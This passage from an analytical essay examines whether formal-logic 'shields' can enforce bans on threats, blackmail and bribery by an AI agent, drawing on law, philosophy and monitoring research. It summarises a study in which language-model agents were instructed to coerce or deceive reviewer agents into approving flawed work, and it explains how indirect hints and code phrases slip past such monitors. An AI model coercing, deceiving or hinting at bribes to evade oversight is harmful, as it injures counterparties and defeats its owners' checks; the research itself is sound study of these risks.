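However, the formula does not detect bluffs. Suppose the agent would have ordered in June even if the roaster had refused. Then u(t) is also 1,000 and the rule detects no violation, although the roaster believed the message and gave up 10 per cent of its price. Nozick's conditions cover this case because they require only that the claim be credible. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrong, and wrong in a different way, than a deliberately false warning about harm from some other source. To detect bluffs, the engineer would have to replace u(t) with the profit the message leads the roaster to expect, and somebody would have to interpret the message to determine that profit.

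### Verifying them requires a model of the alternatives

Hyperproperties are formal, and computers can check some of them, so someone might reply that they rescue the formal approach. *HyperLTL* extends linear temporal logic to refer to several runs at once, and *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) reports a prototype that used it to verify security policies. The ban on threats above compares only two runs at a time, which makes it one of the easier kinds to check. An engineer can join two copies of a system into a larger one and check an ordinary rule on the combination. Schneider describes in *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* how existing tools for checking the designs of industrial systems can do this. Clarkson and Schneider had no complete verification method even for the hyperproperties that resemble safety properties, but the approach works for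 real programs.

This approach works for programs because their code determines T. For the café, T also has to describe what the owner would have done about June and how the roaster would have fared. The rough abstraction that a shield normally uses would not be enough, because it would include both a run in which the café orders anyway and one in which it changes roasters, since the record is compatible with either. There would then always be a pair of runs that violates the rule, and the shield would block every attempt to bargain, honest or not.

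Collecting runs as they happen doesn't solve this either. According to *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021), a monitor for such rules has to store all the runs it has seen and keep rechecking the growing set. A server that handles the same request thousands of times will eventually produce runs worth comparing. But the café goes through this particular May only once, so the monitor can record the run with the message or the run without it, but not both. Engineers could rerun the agent without the message and see whether it still places the order, which would help if the decision was entirely the agent's. But if the owner had been talking to another roaster, the outcome would also depend on what she would have decided, and engineers can't rerun her decisions.

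*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) deals with missing runs directly. In one example, a rule requires every run to look, to an outside observer, like some run that began in a non-secret state. A monitor that only watches the system can never report a violation, because a matching run might still appear later, or confirm compliance, because the next run might have no match. The paper therefore has the engineer supply a "generator" along with the rule, which is a function that constructs the runs to compare with. If the generator produces at least every run that could begin in a non-secret state, and none of them matches what the monitor has just observed, there is a violation.

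A generator can also construct runs that the system will never produce. Chalupa and colleagues use this to check programs that do several things at once against an idealized version that does them one at a time. A moral baseline needs a similar constructed run. If the slave owner beats the slave every morning, observing or simulating the household will never produce a run in which he leaves the slave alone, so whoever writes the rule has to supply it.

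Data about behavior can help an engineer judge whether a generator for the predictive baseline constructs runs that match how the café and the roaster would have behaved, but it cannot show whether a generator for the moral baseline matches what the café owes the roaster. Somebody has to decide what is owed before the rest can be computed. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, show that even the moral part can take a mathematical form. They represent a person's possible ways of living as vectors and her basic entitlements as thresholds, and use this to distinguish assistance from coercion. But they warn against using the model to automate compliance, and expect that anyone who tried would face serious ethical and technical difficulties.

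### Blackmail

Blackmail is a problem for the moral baseline. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to report a criminal to the police unless he enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting crimes and inviting people to join a trial are both lawful. A report would not leave the criminal worse off than he ought to be, since he has no right to go unpunished. The proposal therefore looks like an offer of silence when compared with what the proposer owes him.

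Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. The legal theorist Mitchell Berman derives the wrong of a threat from the wrong of the act threatened, so his account also has difficulty here, where the threatened act is not wrong. Anderson disputes Berman's account on other grounds. Some defenders of moral accounts therefore add that a proposal is also illegitimate if it unduly connects a permissible act to a demand.

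A connection between two events seems like a good subject for temporal logic. Let *threat* hold when the agent sends a person a threat to report him, and *demand* when it asks that person for money. The rule

(G ¬threat) ∨ (G ¬demand)

forbids any record that contains both, in either order. It is a safety property, and a shield needs to remember only which of the two it has already seen. But the rule works only if something has already labelled the message as a threat, and that label contains most of the difficulty.

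Suppose the café's kitchen has dangerous wiring and the landlord is holding a deposit of 3,000 dollars. On Monday, the agent tells him that it will report the wiring to the city on Friday. On Tuesday, it asks for the deposit back by Thursday. An honest agent might send both messages because both matters need attention, and would report the wiring whether or not the landlord paid. A blackmailer would send the same two messages but keep quiet if he paid. The two agents would therefore act differently on Friday if he paid, but by then the shield has let both messages through. If an engineer replaced *threat* with a label that a program can set easily, such as "mentions a report to the authorities", the rule would stop the honest agent from asking for the deposit.

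Even explicit wording may not show whether a threat is coercive. "Pay us 3,000 dollars or we will report the wiring" and "Repair the wiring or we will report it" both make the same report conditional on what the landlord does. A responsible tenant would write the second. The demand for payment is harder to classify if the landlord already owes the café the 3,000 dollars. A label for conditional threats would cover all of these cases, but somebody would still have to decide which demands are properly connected to the report.

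### Pressure through deadlines and delay reports

An agent can also apply pressure without writing anything that looks like a threat. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents built on current language models could persuade, deceive or coerce one another. In three of their five simulated settings, an applicant agent asked a reviewer agent to approve something that deserved rejection: a product feature with gaps in its privacy protection, code with a security flaw, or a scientific report with undisclosed departures from its registered plan. The agents exchanged at most eight messages. Six models played the applicant and three played the reviewer, with 100 runs for each combination of pairing, scenario and condition.

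In the coercion runs, the applicant had extra tools and instructions to use coercive threats. Smith and colleagues chose tools that would fit its job and described them as plainly as any others. In the scientific setting, the applicant could set the submission deadline, file delay reports against the reviewer, and notify the lead author or flag her to the research consortium. Enough delay reports would trigger a formal review of the reviewer's role. The lead author, a fictional Dr Mara Ellison, needed the publication to get tenure. The applicant had to discover all this by querying the project's status. The reviewer received an alert whenever the applicant filed a report, so the applicant could file one and then threaten another.

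The table gives the change in the approval rate, in percentage points, compared with control runs in which the applicant simply presented its submission.

| Setting | Runs in which the applicant attempted coercion | All runs with the instruction to coerce |
|---|---|---|
| privacy review | no effect | no effect |
| code review | about +30 | +13.86 |
| scientific report | about +30 | +8.56 |
| all three pooled | +14.96 | +5.72 |

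The figures for all runs are lower largely because one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to coerce in 95 per cent of its runs. The figures for attempts probably overstate the effect, since they compare runs that Smith and colleagues selected in different ways. A second method that avoids this problem gives a pooled effect of about 9.5 points, or about 6 after a correction for its own bias. Both columns also include the effect of extra chances, because an applicant told to coerce could continue after a rejection, while a control run ended at the reviewer's first decision. Deception had a much larger effect than coercion, at 31.20 points across all runs in which the applicant was told to deceive.

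It is unclear how many of these approvals were coerced in Nozick's sense, because his sixth condition requires the reviewer to have approved partly to avoid the threatened consequence. Of the 943 approvals that followed a threat, 99.7 per cent came either in the reviewer's first reply or after the applicant had also argued its case. The reviewer mentioned the threats or their costs in 71 sentences of the approval messages, but never as a reason for approving. In 80 per cent of the rejections that followed a threat, the reviewer named the coercion. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have persuaded the reviewer, or that they may have given it a way to yield to the threat without appearing to do so.

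The averages can't show whether any single approval would have happened without the pressure. Smith and colleagues could estimate the pressure's effect because they ran the same scenarios hundreds of times with and without it, which nobody can do with an ordinary office dispute. They also knew which applicants were supposed to coerce because they had written the instructions, and they used language models to identify the threats in the transcripts.

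A shield in a real office would have only the log. Suppose the log shows that a review is two days late and that the applicant has filed a delay report. One applicant might file it because the rules require a report on every late review, and another to frighten the reviewer into approving. Only the first applicant would also have filed it against a late reviewer who was clearly about to approve. The experiment also produced a borderline case. The two Claude models almost never made threats in these three settings, but in about a quarter of their runs they used one of the tools that could punish the reviewer, nearly always to record that the code review was blocking the release. Smith and colleagues call this routine, and ambiguous at most. The entry may also have been true while the reviewer was withholding approval.

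These results do not show how often agents would coerce each other at work. Smith and colleagues asked six practitioners to comment on the privacy setting. They dropped an earlier design in which the applicant could cut off the reviewer's access to its tools, because real organizations keep such permissions separate. They replaced it with deadlines, messages to stakeholders and performance reports, which the practitioners considered more authentic. They still acknowledge that few real deployments would let an applicant control the deadlines or file binding reports against its own reviewer. They gave the applicant this authority to measure how well an agent uses such power, and did not test whether an agent could obtain it.

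## Bribery and what the parties understand a payment to mean

The café owner's agent must not bribe officials either. Legislatures and courts have defined bribery in some detail, so we can ask how much of the definition a shield could check. US federal law forbids a public official to "corruptly" accept, or agree to accept, anything of value in return for being influenced in an official act. The Supreme Court interpreted these words in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016). *United States Supreme Court Decision*, by the Iowa Legislative Services Agency, explains that a similar law for state and local officials also covers whoever "corruptly gives, offers, or agrees to give" a payment.

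### The elements of the offence

An element of the offence is observable if a sensor or database can record it, and mental if it depends on what somebody believes or intends. It is relational if it depends on how people or events are connected, and conventional if it depends on what people or institutions treat something as. Most elements of bribery fit more than one of these categories.

| Element | Kind | What a database could supply | What it could miss |
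|---|---|---|---|
| a thing of value | mostly observable | the amount paid | a favour, or a loan on friendly terms |
| a recipient with a public duty | relational and conventional | a register of officials | a payment through a relative |
| an official act | conventional, sometimes mental | pending permit applications | a word to the colleague who decides |
| a payment in return for the act | mental and relational | the dates of the payment and the decision | an understanding that nobody put into words |
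| a corrupt purpose | mental and partly conventional | circumstantial evidence | the purpose itself |

A fact that depends on convention can still be easy to observe. Whether somebody is a licensing officer depends entirely on what the city counts as an appointment, but a shield can check the city's staff list.

The applicable law can be an ordinary label too. Suppose the owner opens a second café abroad, and a clerk there wants 50 dollars to stamp a permit this week instead of next month. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act makes an exception for payments that speed up or secure routine government action, such as processing papers or connecting a water supply. The UK Bribery Act 2010 has no such exception. Let *pay* hold when the agent pays an official personally, *uk* when the UK Act applies, and *routine* when the payment falls under the American exception. Leaving aside honest payments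 to officials for the moment, the rule is

G ¬(pay ∧ (uk ∨ ¬routine))

The owner's lawyer can set *uk* once for the whole business. *Routine* is harder to set because the American exception depends on the payment's purpose. It covers a payment to speed up a stamp the owner is entitled to, but not one to influence a clerk who is free to refuse her.

### The governor's meetings

While Robert McDonnell was governor of Virginia, he and his wife accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from Jonnie Williams, a businessman who wanted the state's universities to study his company's nutritional supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings for him, hosted events and contacted other officials. A jury convicted McDonnell, but the Supreme Court unanimously vacated the convictions because the trial judge's instructions to the jury defined "official act" too broadly.

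Under the narrower definition in Chief Justice Roberts's opinion, an official act is a decision or action on a specific matter that involves a formal exercise of government power. Whether a state university will begin a study is specific enough to qualify, but "Virginia business and economic development" is too general. Setting up a meeting is not an official act by itself, but it can be one if the official uses the meeting to pressure whoever decides, or to give advice that he knows or intends will be the basis for the decision.

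A governor who phones a health official and says "Please see Mr Williams about his supplement" might be doing a constituent a courtesy or performing an official act. A recording of the call could be the same either way, so matched pairs can exist on the official's side of the exchange as well as the payer's.

The jury had much more evidence than a shield would. On 16 February 2012, McDonnell emailed Williams about the paperwork for a 50,000-dollar loan. A few minutes later he emailed his own counsel about "Anatabloc issues" at two universities. A temporal formula could easily detect two messages sent so close together, but it could not determine whether the second was in return for the loan. Witnesses disagreed even about events they had attended. At a lunch in the governor's mansion, the company handed out free samples, along with eight cheques for 25,000 dollars each that researchers could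 use to prepare grant proposals. Williams said the purpose was to launch the product, while the governor's counsel said it was just lunch.

People also disagreed about what counted as pressure. An aide who met Williams at the governor's request testified that she felt no pressure to do anything beyond holding the meeting. A university employee who had never spoken to the governor about Anatabloc listed arguments for and against studying it, and the first argument against was political pressure from the governor.

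Roberts writes that the agreement linking a payment to an official act "need not be explicit", and that the official need not say what he will do or even intend to do it. It is enough that he accepts something of value "knowing that it was given with the expectation" of an official act in return. This condition depends on what the official knows about the payer's expectation. In an earlier case, *Evans v. United States* (1992), Justice Kennedy reasoned that if the law required express terms, people could defeat it with "knowing winks and nods". The law review article *Applying Citizens United to Ordinary Corruption* argues that lower courts went further after *Evans* and diluted the requirement that the exchange be specific.

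A rule based only on observable events, such as a ban on any gift to an official who later helps the giver, would also cover innocent conduct. Roberts describes homeowners who invite an official to join them at a ball game and later ask why it took five days to restore their power after a storm. If the official makes a phone call for them, the record contains a gift followed by help. Roberts worries that treating such contacts as potential bribery would discourage officials from answering ordinary requests.

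### Payments that come after the decision

A rule based on the order of events seems more promising, since temporal logic handles order well. In 2013, the city of Portage, Indiana, bought five trash trucks from a local dealer. The next year, the dealer sent the mayor, James Snyder, a cheque for 13,000 dollars. Snyder said it was for consulting on information technology and health insurance, but no written contract or work product came to light. Prosecutors called it an illegal gratuity, a reward given after an official act without any earlier agreement.

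In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the law for state and local officials covers bribes but not gratuities. Federal officials are subject to separate laws on each, and face up to 15 years in prison for a bribe and up to two for a gratuity.

A shield could easily detect that the cheque came after the contract. However, the Iowa Legislative Services Agency notes that a reward can still be a bribe if the official acted under an earlier agreement. What matters is therefore when the parties reached an understanding, not when the money moved. An engineer can write this with the same operator as the approval rule. If *agreed* and *decided* mark the understanding and the official's decision, then

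¬decided U agreed

means that there was no decision before the understanding. The formula is as simple as the one for approvals, but a payment system has a field for approvals and none for corrupt understandings.

If the parties had no understanding until after the trucks were ordered, the cheque cannot have been a bribe for that order, but it might have been a bribe for the next one. A dealer who hopes to sell more trucks can send a cheque both as thanks and as a sign of what the mayor could expect for another order, and the mayor may or may not understand it that way.

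The justices also disagreed about how well the word "corruptly" separates criminal gratuities from harmless ones. Howe (2024), in *Supreme Court limits scope of anti-bribery law*, reports that Justice Kavanaugh, for the majority, objected that the government had offered no "remotely clear lines" between the two. Justice Jackson, in dissent, thought that "corruptly" and the statute's other limits were enough, and that the law did not threaten teachers who accept fruit baskets or newspaper carriers who get Christmas tips. Most people would agree with her about the fruit baskets, but hardly anyone could write down the rule they used to decide.

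### Four payments of 500 dollars

People recognize a fruit basket as a present because they share conventions about presents. The philosopher John Searle described such conventions with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A printed piece of paper (X) counts as a 20-dollar bill (Y) within the US monetary system (C) only because people accept the system. In the case of a payment, X is the transfer of money and Y is its social meaning.

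Suppose the licensing officer in the café owner's city waits tables on Saturdays and keeps the books of small firms on Sundays, and his daughter is about to get married. The agent sends him 500 dollars. This might be any of four things:

- a tip, because he served the café's staff party and guests in this city customarily leave something extra
- a wedding gift, because the owner is an old friend of the family and guests give the couple money
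- a consultancy fee, because he spent a Sunday sorting out her accounts under a contract
- a bribe, because he will approve her terrace in return

The payer, the payee and the amount are the same each time. The record could include some of the context as ordinary labels, such as a restaurant bill, an invitation or an invoice. A shield could reasonably block a payment with none of these labels.

A payment can be a bribe even when the occasion for it is real. Williams gave 15,000 dollars towards the expenses of an actual wedding, that of one of the McDonnells' daughters. Deciding whether the owner's 500 dollars is a wedding gift or a bribe disguised as one requires knowing what guests like her usually give, whether she would have given it to a friend with no say over her permit, and what the officer thinks he owes her for it.

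The four payments also differ in whose conventions matter. If the officer and the owner both treat the money as a tip, that largely makes it one. But a payment can still be a bribe even if they both sincerely regard it as local hospitality. Under the UK Bribery Act, the test is what a reasonable person in the United Kingdom would expect of someone in the recipient's position, and courts disregard local custom unless the local written law permits or requires it. American courts give custom some weight. Roberts cites a 1914 decision that custom, as well as a written rule, can make something an official action, but he adds that not everything officials customarily do is one.

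A legislature can thus fix C, and an engineer can then record it as a label. But the label "UK law" does not determine whether a particular wedding gift is a bribe, because somebody still has to judge what a reasonable person would expect.

### Cases that no list foresees

If an engineer tried to list everything that counts as a thing of value or an official act, the list would probably be incomplete. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that such lists cannot be complete for most words about the world. However carefully people define "cat", they have not decided whether the word covers an animal that seems like an ordinary cat until it suddenly grows enormous. He called this "open texture". It differs from ordinary vagueness, such as uncertainty about how few hairs make a man bald, because it comes from possibilities that nobody thought of.

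H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers ordinary cars, but the people who wrote it may never have considered an electric toy car. If a child brings one, the question stays open until somebody weighs the quiet of the park against the child's enjoyment and decides.

The term "official act" raised a similar problem. The statute's definition covers a decision or action on any "question" or "matter", among other things. Roberts found that some dictionary definitions of both words were broad enough to include a typical meeting and others were too narrow. He chose the narrow ones because neighbouring words, such as "suit" and "proceeding", refer to formal exercises of power. The appeals court had upheld the broader reading the year before, so although nothing about meetings had changed, a shield built on its definition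 would have been out of date within a year.

Open texture causes a different problem from matched pairs. The argument from identical records depends on every case having a correct verdict, but an unforeseen case may have none until somebody decides it. Suppose the café's agent offers to post fifty glowing reviews of a shop owned by the licensing officer's wife. Even if the record contained every relevant fact, people could still disagree about whether a good review is a thing of value. The shield has to allow or block the offer anyway, so it applies whatever default the engineer chose.

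Even the rule on large transfers was unclear about gift cards, but the problem is worse for bribery because people who want to bribe officials look for forms of payment that are not yet on any list.

### The driver and the police officer

People who want to pay a bribe look for words that don't amount to an offer. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) explains why with the example of a driver stopped by police for running a red light. He can say nothing and take the ticket, offer the officer 50 dollars to let him go, or remark that the best thing might be "to take care of it here". The driver doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt and would accept a bribe, or honest and would arrest him for offering one.

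Let q be the proportion of honest officers, c₀ the cost of the bribe, c₁ the cost of the ticket and c₂ the cost of an arrest, with c₀ < c₁ < c₂. Suppose first that honest and corrupt officers have the same probability p of treating a given remark as a bribe and acting on it. The driver's expected cost is then

y = q[c₂p + c₁(1 − p)] + (1 − q)[c₀p + c₁(1 − p)]

which simplifies to

y = c₁ + p[q(c₂ − c₀) − (c₁ − c₀)]

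The more direct the remark, the higher p is. Since y changes linearly with p, the cheapest choice is always at one end, and a hint is never the single best choice in this version of the model. The driver should say nothing if q is above (c₁ − c₀)/(c₂ − c₀), and make an open offer if it is below. Suppose the bribe costs 50 dollars, the ticket 100 and the arrest 500, in the 1 : 2 : 10 ratio used in *Rationales for Indirect Speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010). The critical value of q is then 50/450, or about 11 per cent. If the ticket costs 450 dollars instead, it rises to 400/450, or about 89 per cent.

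That changes if honest officers need more certainty before they act. In Lee and Pinker's illustration, a corrupt officer takes the money once he is 80 per cent sure that the driver is offering a bribe, but an honest officer makes an arrest only at 99 per cent. A hint that leaves either officer 90 per cent sure gets the driver off if the officer is corrupt and costs him only the ticket if the officer is honest. Its expected cost is qc₁ + (1 − q)c₀. With the ticket at 100 dollars again, the expected costs in dollars are:

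| Honest officers | Say nothing | Hint | Open offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 100 | 52.50 | 72.50 |
| 50 per cent | 100 | 75 | 275 |
| 95 per cent | 100 | 97.50 | 477.50 |

The hint is cheapest in every row. This would be true of any mix that includes both kinds of officer, because a hint works on the corrupt ones and never costs more than the ticket.

The result depends on the gap between the two thresholds, which Pinker and colleagues defend by pointing out that drivers sometimes make the same remarks innocently. An honest officer who arrests drivers for hinting will therefore sometimes arrest an innocent one, and may face a complaint of false arrest.

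Lee and Pinker tested the model by asking Harvard students to imagine a road trip through a fictitious former Soviet republic. The students learned what share of the local police were honest and what a bribe, a ticket and an arrest would cost, and then divided 100 points among four remarks that ranged from vague to overt. As the model predicts, they preferred vaguer remarks when more officers were honest and more direct ones when the ticket was expensive. They also thought a hint was more likely to get a corrupt officer to accept a bribe than to get an honest one to make an arrest. However, the analysis included only 23 students, and none of them had to bribe anybody, so the experiment is better evidence of what people expect of hints than of how real bribery works.

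A shield that reads an agent's messages has to make much the same judgment as the honest officer, but it can act on less certainty because blocking a message usually does less harm than a failed arrest. The owner could set the shield to block at 70 per cent certainty. If a corrupt official needs 80 per cent, any hint clear enough for him would also be clear enough for the shield.

This works only if the shield can interpret hints as well as the official can. Pinker and colleagues stress that people interpret a hint from its context, including the earlier conversation and the speaker's body language and tone of voice. The official may also know what happened to the last applicant who made such a remark. He could be 90 per cent sure that a message offers a bribe when a shield that has only the text estimates the probability at 30 per cent. Lowering the shield's threshold to 30 per cent would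 block many innocent messages. The two people also have good reason to choose words that mean more to them than to anyone else listening.

People hint at bribes even when there is no risk of arrest. A restaurant critic whose magazine sent him to bribe head waiters for a table found the prospect alarming, and said things like "I was wondering if you might have a cancellation". Pinker and colleagues explain this by the relationship between the two. A head waiter normally assigns tables as he pleases, and an open offer of money would turn that authority into something the diner can buy. A hint lets both carry on as before if the head waiter refuses. If the diner instead gave him 20 dollars on the way out, after a good dinner, it would be a tip.

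An open offer also produces what Pinker and colleagues call common knowledge. The driver and the officer both know that the driver has offered a bribe, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. After a hint, both may be nearly certain of what it meant, but the driver can still wonder whether the officer noticed it, and the officer can wonder whether the driver realizes that he noticed. *Communication and deniability*, a later paper, adds that a speaker can always deny an unstated meaning in theory, but that some denials are far more credible than others.

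### Logics of belief and convention

Logicians can write such layers of knowledge down exactly, so someone might object that a formal rule can express a ban on bribery after all. The operator K, which earlier described what an observer of a system knows, can just as well describe what an official knows. Let K_o φ mean that the official knows φ, let K_p φ mean that the payer knows it, and let B_p φ mean that the payer believes it. If r stands for "the official will approve the permit in return for the money", the condition that Roberts treats as sufficient for an agreement is roughly

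accept ∧ K_o B_p r

The official accepts the money, knowing that the payer expects the permit in return.

The difference between a hint and an open offer is just as easy to state. Let m be "the payer meant the remark as an offer", and let E m abbreviate K_p m ∧ K_o m, meaning that both people know m. After a successful hint, E m is true. After an open offer, the infinite conjunction E m ∧ E E m ∧ E E E m ∧ …, which logicians abbreviate as C m, is also true.

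The phrase "in return for" in r means more than "if the official accepts the money, the permit will follow". In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its second half is true, so an honest applicant who gives a wedding present and expects to get her permit on its merits also believes this statement. To exclude her, an engineer would have to add that the payer expects no permit without the money, or at least a smaller chance of one. Like the definition of a threat, this condition compares what happens with what would otherwise have happened.

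Conventions have a logic as well. In *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996), Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot turned "counts as" into a logical connective. They wrote A ⇒ₛ B for "A counts as B in institution s", and used a second operator, Dₛ, for what holds according to that institution. The two are connected by the principle

(A ⇒ₛ B) → Dₛ(A → B)

If A counts as B in an institution, then according to that institution, B holds whenever A does. For example, if the fall of an auctioneer's hammer counts as a sale in an institution, and the institution recognizes that the hammer has fallen, then according to the institution there has been a sale. An engineer can apply the same principle to the consultant's remark that her brother would "look after" the application. Given the premise that those words count as a corrupt offer in a particular licensing office, a program can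 derive that she has made such an offer there.

These logics do show that belief and social meaning are precise enough to write as formulas. They also help find mistakes in a rule. For example, a rule that required C m would catch only open offers and miss nearly every bribe a careful person would make.

The formulas describe how the parts of the prohibition fit together, but a program that applies them needs the beliefs and conventions as premises. To evaluate K_o B_p r, it needs a model of which situations the official considers possible and, in each of them, which situations the payer considers possible. A payment order doesn't contain this information, and both the payer and the official have reason to conceal it. To use A ⇒ₛ B, the program needs someone who knows the licensing office to specify which remarks count as offers there. A code phrase works only while outsiders don't understand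 it, so the people who use it will change it once they suspect an outsider does. The old premise is then false, and the program can't derive the new one from the logic.

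## Adding purpose and meaning to the state as labels

Engineers have an obvious reply to all of this. If the record doesn't show whether a payment is a bribe, they can add a label that does. Let *pay* hold when the agent sends a payment, and let *bribe* hold when that payment is a bribe. The ban is then

G ¬(pay ∧ bribe)

A rule that checks a label is simpler than the approval rule, and a shield can enforce it without memory. The reply is also correct, because the right label gives the two cases in a matched pair different records. Labels such as "for treatment" or "threat" work the same way.

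But something outside the shield has to set the label. Let λ(c) be the value the labelling function gives *bribe* in case c. The shield guarantees that no payment goes out when λ(c) is true, so it is guaranteed to stop every bribe only if λ(c) is true in every case that really is a bribe.

Every shield depends on accurate labels, but some labels leave more for the shield to calculate than others. In the water tank example, a sensor supplies the level, and the shield calculates the 93-litre limit. The *bribe* label already records the judgment that the act is prohibited, so the shield has nothing left to calculate.

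Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 payments to consultants, of which 20 are bribes. The labelling function catches 18 of the bribes and wrongly labels 49 of the 980 honest payments as bribes. The shield repeats these errors, so it lets two bribes through and blocks 49 honest payments. The proof that no payment labelled as a bribe leaves the account is still valid, and it would be valid even if the labelling function caught no bribes.

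Planning ahead also becomes harder. Earlier, the shield blocked the agent from signing a contract that allowed a supplier to collect 25,000 dollars without approval. To do the same for bribes, it needs an abstraction that specifies when *bribe* can become true. If the engineers don't know when that can happen, the abstraction has to treat every automatic debit as a possible bribe, and the shield blocks every contract that includes an automatic debit. To avoid this, the engineers would have to work out in advance which contracts could lead to bribes.

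Whether the label helps depends on what information the labelling function has access to. A program that reads only the original record still has to treat the advice case and the permit case alike. A person who knows the licensing office might be able to tell them apart using facts that the record lacks. If the record contains the consultant's words and only their meaning is in doubt, a language model might interpret them as well as a person. In either case, the person or model interprets the situation before the shield receives any input.

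### Privacy law in temporal logic

Privacy law is a good test of this approach because researchers have written a whole set of legal rules as formulas and counted how many of the conditions need human judgment. *Privacy through Accountability* (Datta, 2014) describes the theory behind the formulas, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. The theory treats privacy as a right to the appropriate flow of personal information. What counts as appropriate depends on the social context, such as healthcare, education or friendship.

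Each context has norms about who may pass on what. A norm depends on the roles of the sender, the recipient and the person the information is about, on the type of information, and on the principle under which it is shared. That principle might be consent, notice, or confidentiality, which forbids the recipient to pass the information on. A patient can tell her doctor about her health, but the doctor may not tell people who have no part in treating her.

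The theory captures much of an act's social meaning. The same act can be proper or improper depending on how the parties are related, as with the four payments of 500 dollars. Much of this context is easy to record. A hospital, for example, knows who its doctors are and which patients they treat.

Datta and colleagues expressed these norms in temporal logic. In their model, a state contains each person's roles and knowledge, and actions such as sending a message change the state. A formula separates the runs that respect privacy from those that don't. They used this method to formalise the disclosure clauses of two US laws, the HIPAA Privacy Rule and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers financial institutions.

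Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, give an example based on HIPAA. A hospital may send a patient's health information to somebody only if the recipient is her doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if she has already consented. In simplified form, this is

G (sent → ((doctor ∧ treatment) ∨ O consent))

Here O p ("once p") is true if p holds now or held at an earlier step. A program can look up *doctor* in the hospital's list of roles and *consent* in its log. For *treatment*, Garg and colleagues assume that every message carries a machine-readable label with its purpose, such as "surgery". They leave a person to decide whether that purpose is a kind of treatment.

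They call the purpose label "objective" because a program can read it, but the label can still be false. In the earlier example, a physician sends an X-ray to his own practice. If the practice counts as one of the patient's doctors, the physician labels the message "diagnostic test", and a reviewer agrees that diagnostic tests are a kind of treatment, then the message satisfies the formula whether he wanted a diagnosis or the fee.

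Tschantz and colleagues made this complaint about systems that assume purpose labels, and developed their planning account of purpose in response. Datta worked on both projects, which fit together well because the planning account tests the labels that the other project needs.

### What the program leaves to people

A hospital's log doesn't contain enough information to decide every condition, so Garg and colleagues allow each condition to be true, false or unknown. Their program decides the conditions it can from the log and returns a new formula containing the rest. When the log grows, the program can run again on that formula.

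One rule requires a hospital's records department to answer a patient's request for her own information as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. Suppose Alice asks for her medical record on day 3, and Bob sends her a message on day 11. The program finds the request, confirms that Bob works in the records department, and checks that day 11 is before the deadline on day 33. A person then has to decide whether the message contains Alice's medical record, and whether the hospital could feasibly have answered on day 3 or day 7, the two earlier times in the log since her request.

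Garg and colleagues prove that the program always finishes, that the formula it returns has the same truth value as the original on every later version of the log, and that this formula includes no condition that could already be decided from the log. People reviewing the remaining conditions can therefore rely on the program's part of the work.

The HIPAA formalisation has 84 clauses, which contain 881 conditions.

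| Who or what can settle the condition | Conditions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| a program, without further changes | 303 | 34 per cent |
| a program, after changes such as standard message formats | 402 | 46 per cent |
| a person | 176 | 20 per cent |

Without the changes, people would have to settle 578 conditions, or about two-thirds of the total. With them, a program could settle every condition in 17 of the clauses, at least 80 per cent in another 24, and at least half in 29 more. It could settle none in six clauses, but five of those contain only one condition each. These figures describe the text of the law, not a hospital's workload, because Garg and colleagues had no real data on how often each clause applies.

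Automating the 402 conditions in the middle row probably just moves some of the judgement to the sender. In Alice's case, a person has to read the message to find out what it contains, whereas under the disclosure rule a program can rely on the sender's tags. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the tags might not match the content. Standard tags save a lot of work if senders are honest and careful, but they don't help much against a sender who wants to hide what a message contains.

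According to Datta, the conditions left for people to check include those about purposes and beliefs. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital give a patient's information to the police if the hospital believes her death was suspicious, and no program can read that belief from a log.

Hospitals can leave such questions for an auditor to answer weeks later, but a shield has to decide before the message goes out. Garg and colleagues say that their program could run as a live monitor, but only for rules that contain no subjective conditions and no duties to act in the future. Their proof that the program detects every breach of a safety property at the first check after it happens also excludes subjective conditions. Without a person's answers, it isn't defined whether a rule with subjective conditions has been broken.

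Datta concludes that privacy rules need audits as well as preventive controls, because there may not be enough information at the time of an action to judge its purpose. But nobody can inspect every use of every record. Datta and colleagues model auditing as a game in which a hospital chooses which uses to inspect and how severely to punish violations, and an employee who may know the hospital's strategy chooses which violations to attempt. Heavy punishments deter violations but also make the hospital a worse place to work. The café owner could similarly review her agent's payments every month, but she would find a bribe only after the official had the money.

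### Language models as labellers

An agent may make hundreds of payments a day, too many for its owner to judge each one beforehand, so engineers often use a language model as the judge. However well the model judges, the system first has to decide which conditions need a judge. A database query can check whether "the consultant has a written contract", but deciding whether "the fee is reasonable for the work" takes judgement. If the system checks the fee with a query too, it might approve any fee with an invoice attached, and nobody would notice.

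*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether language models can identify which conditions a fixed procedure could settle from stated facts and which need interpretation. The study used 832 conditions from six sources and tested four models: Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. It did not test whether the models can correctly decide whether a condition is met.

Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa:

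κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of conditions on which two models agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each model gives each answer. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

On clear cases, agreement corrected for chance (κ) was between 0.92 and 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, it was only 0.20 to 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of these conditions as ones a fixed procedure could settle. Llama classified 145 that way, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. The two models agreed on 123 of the 231 conditions, or 53 per cent. Chance alone would produce 42 per cent agreement, so κ was about 0.20.

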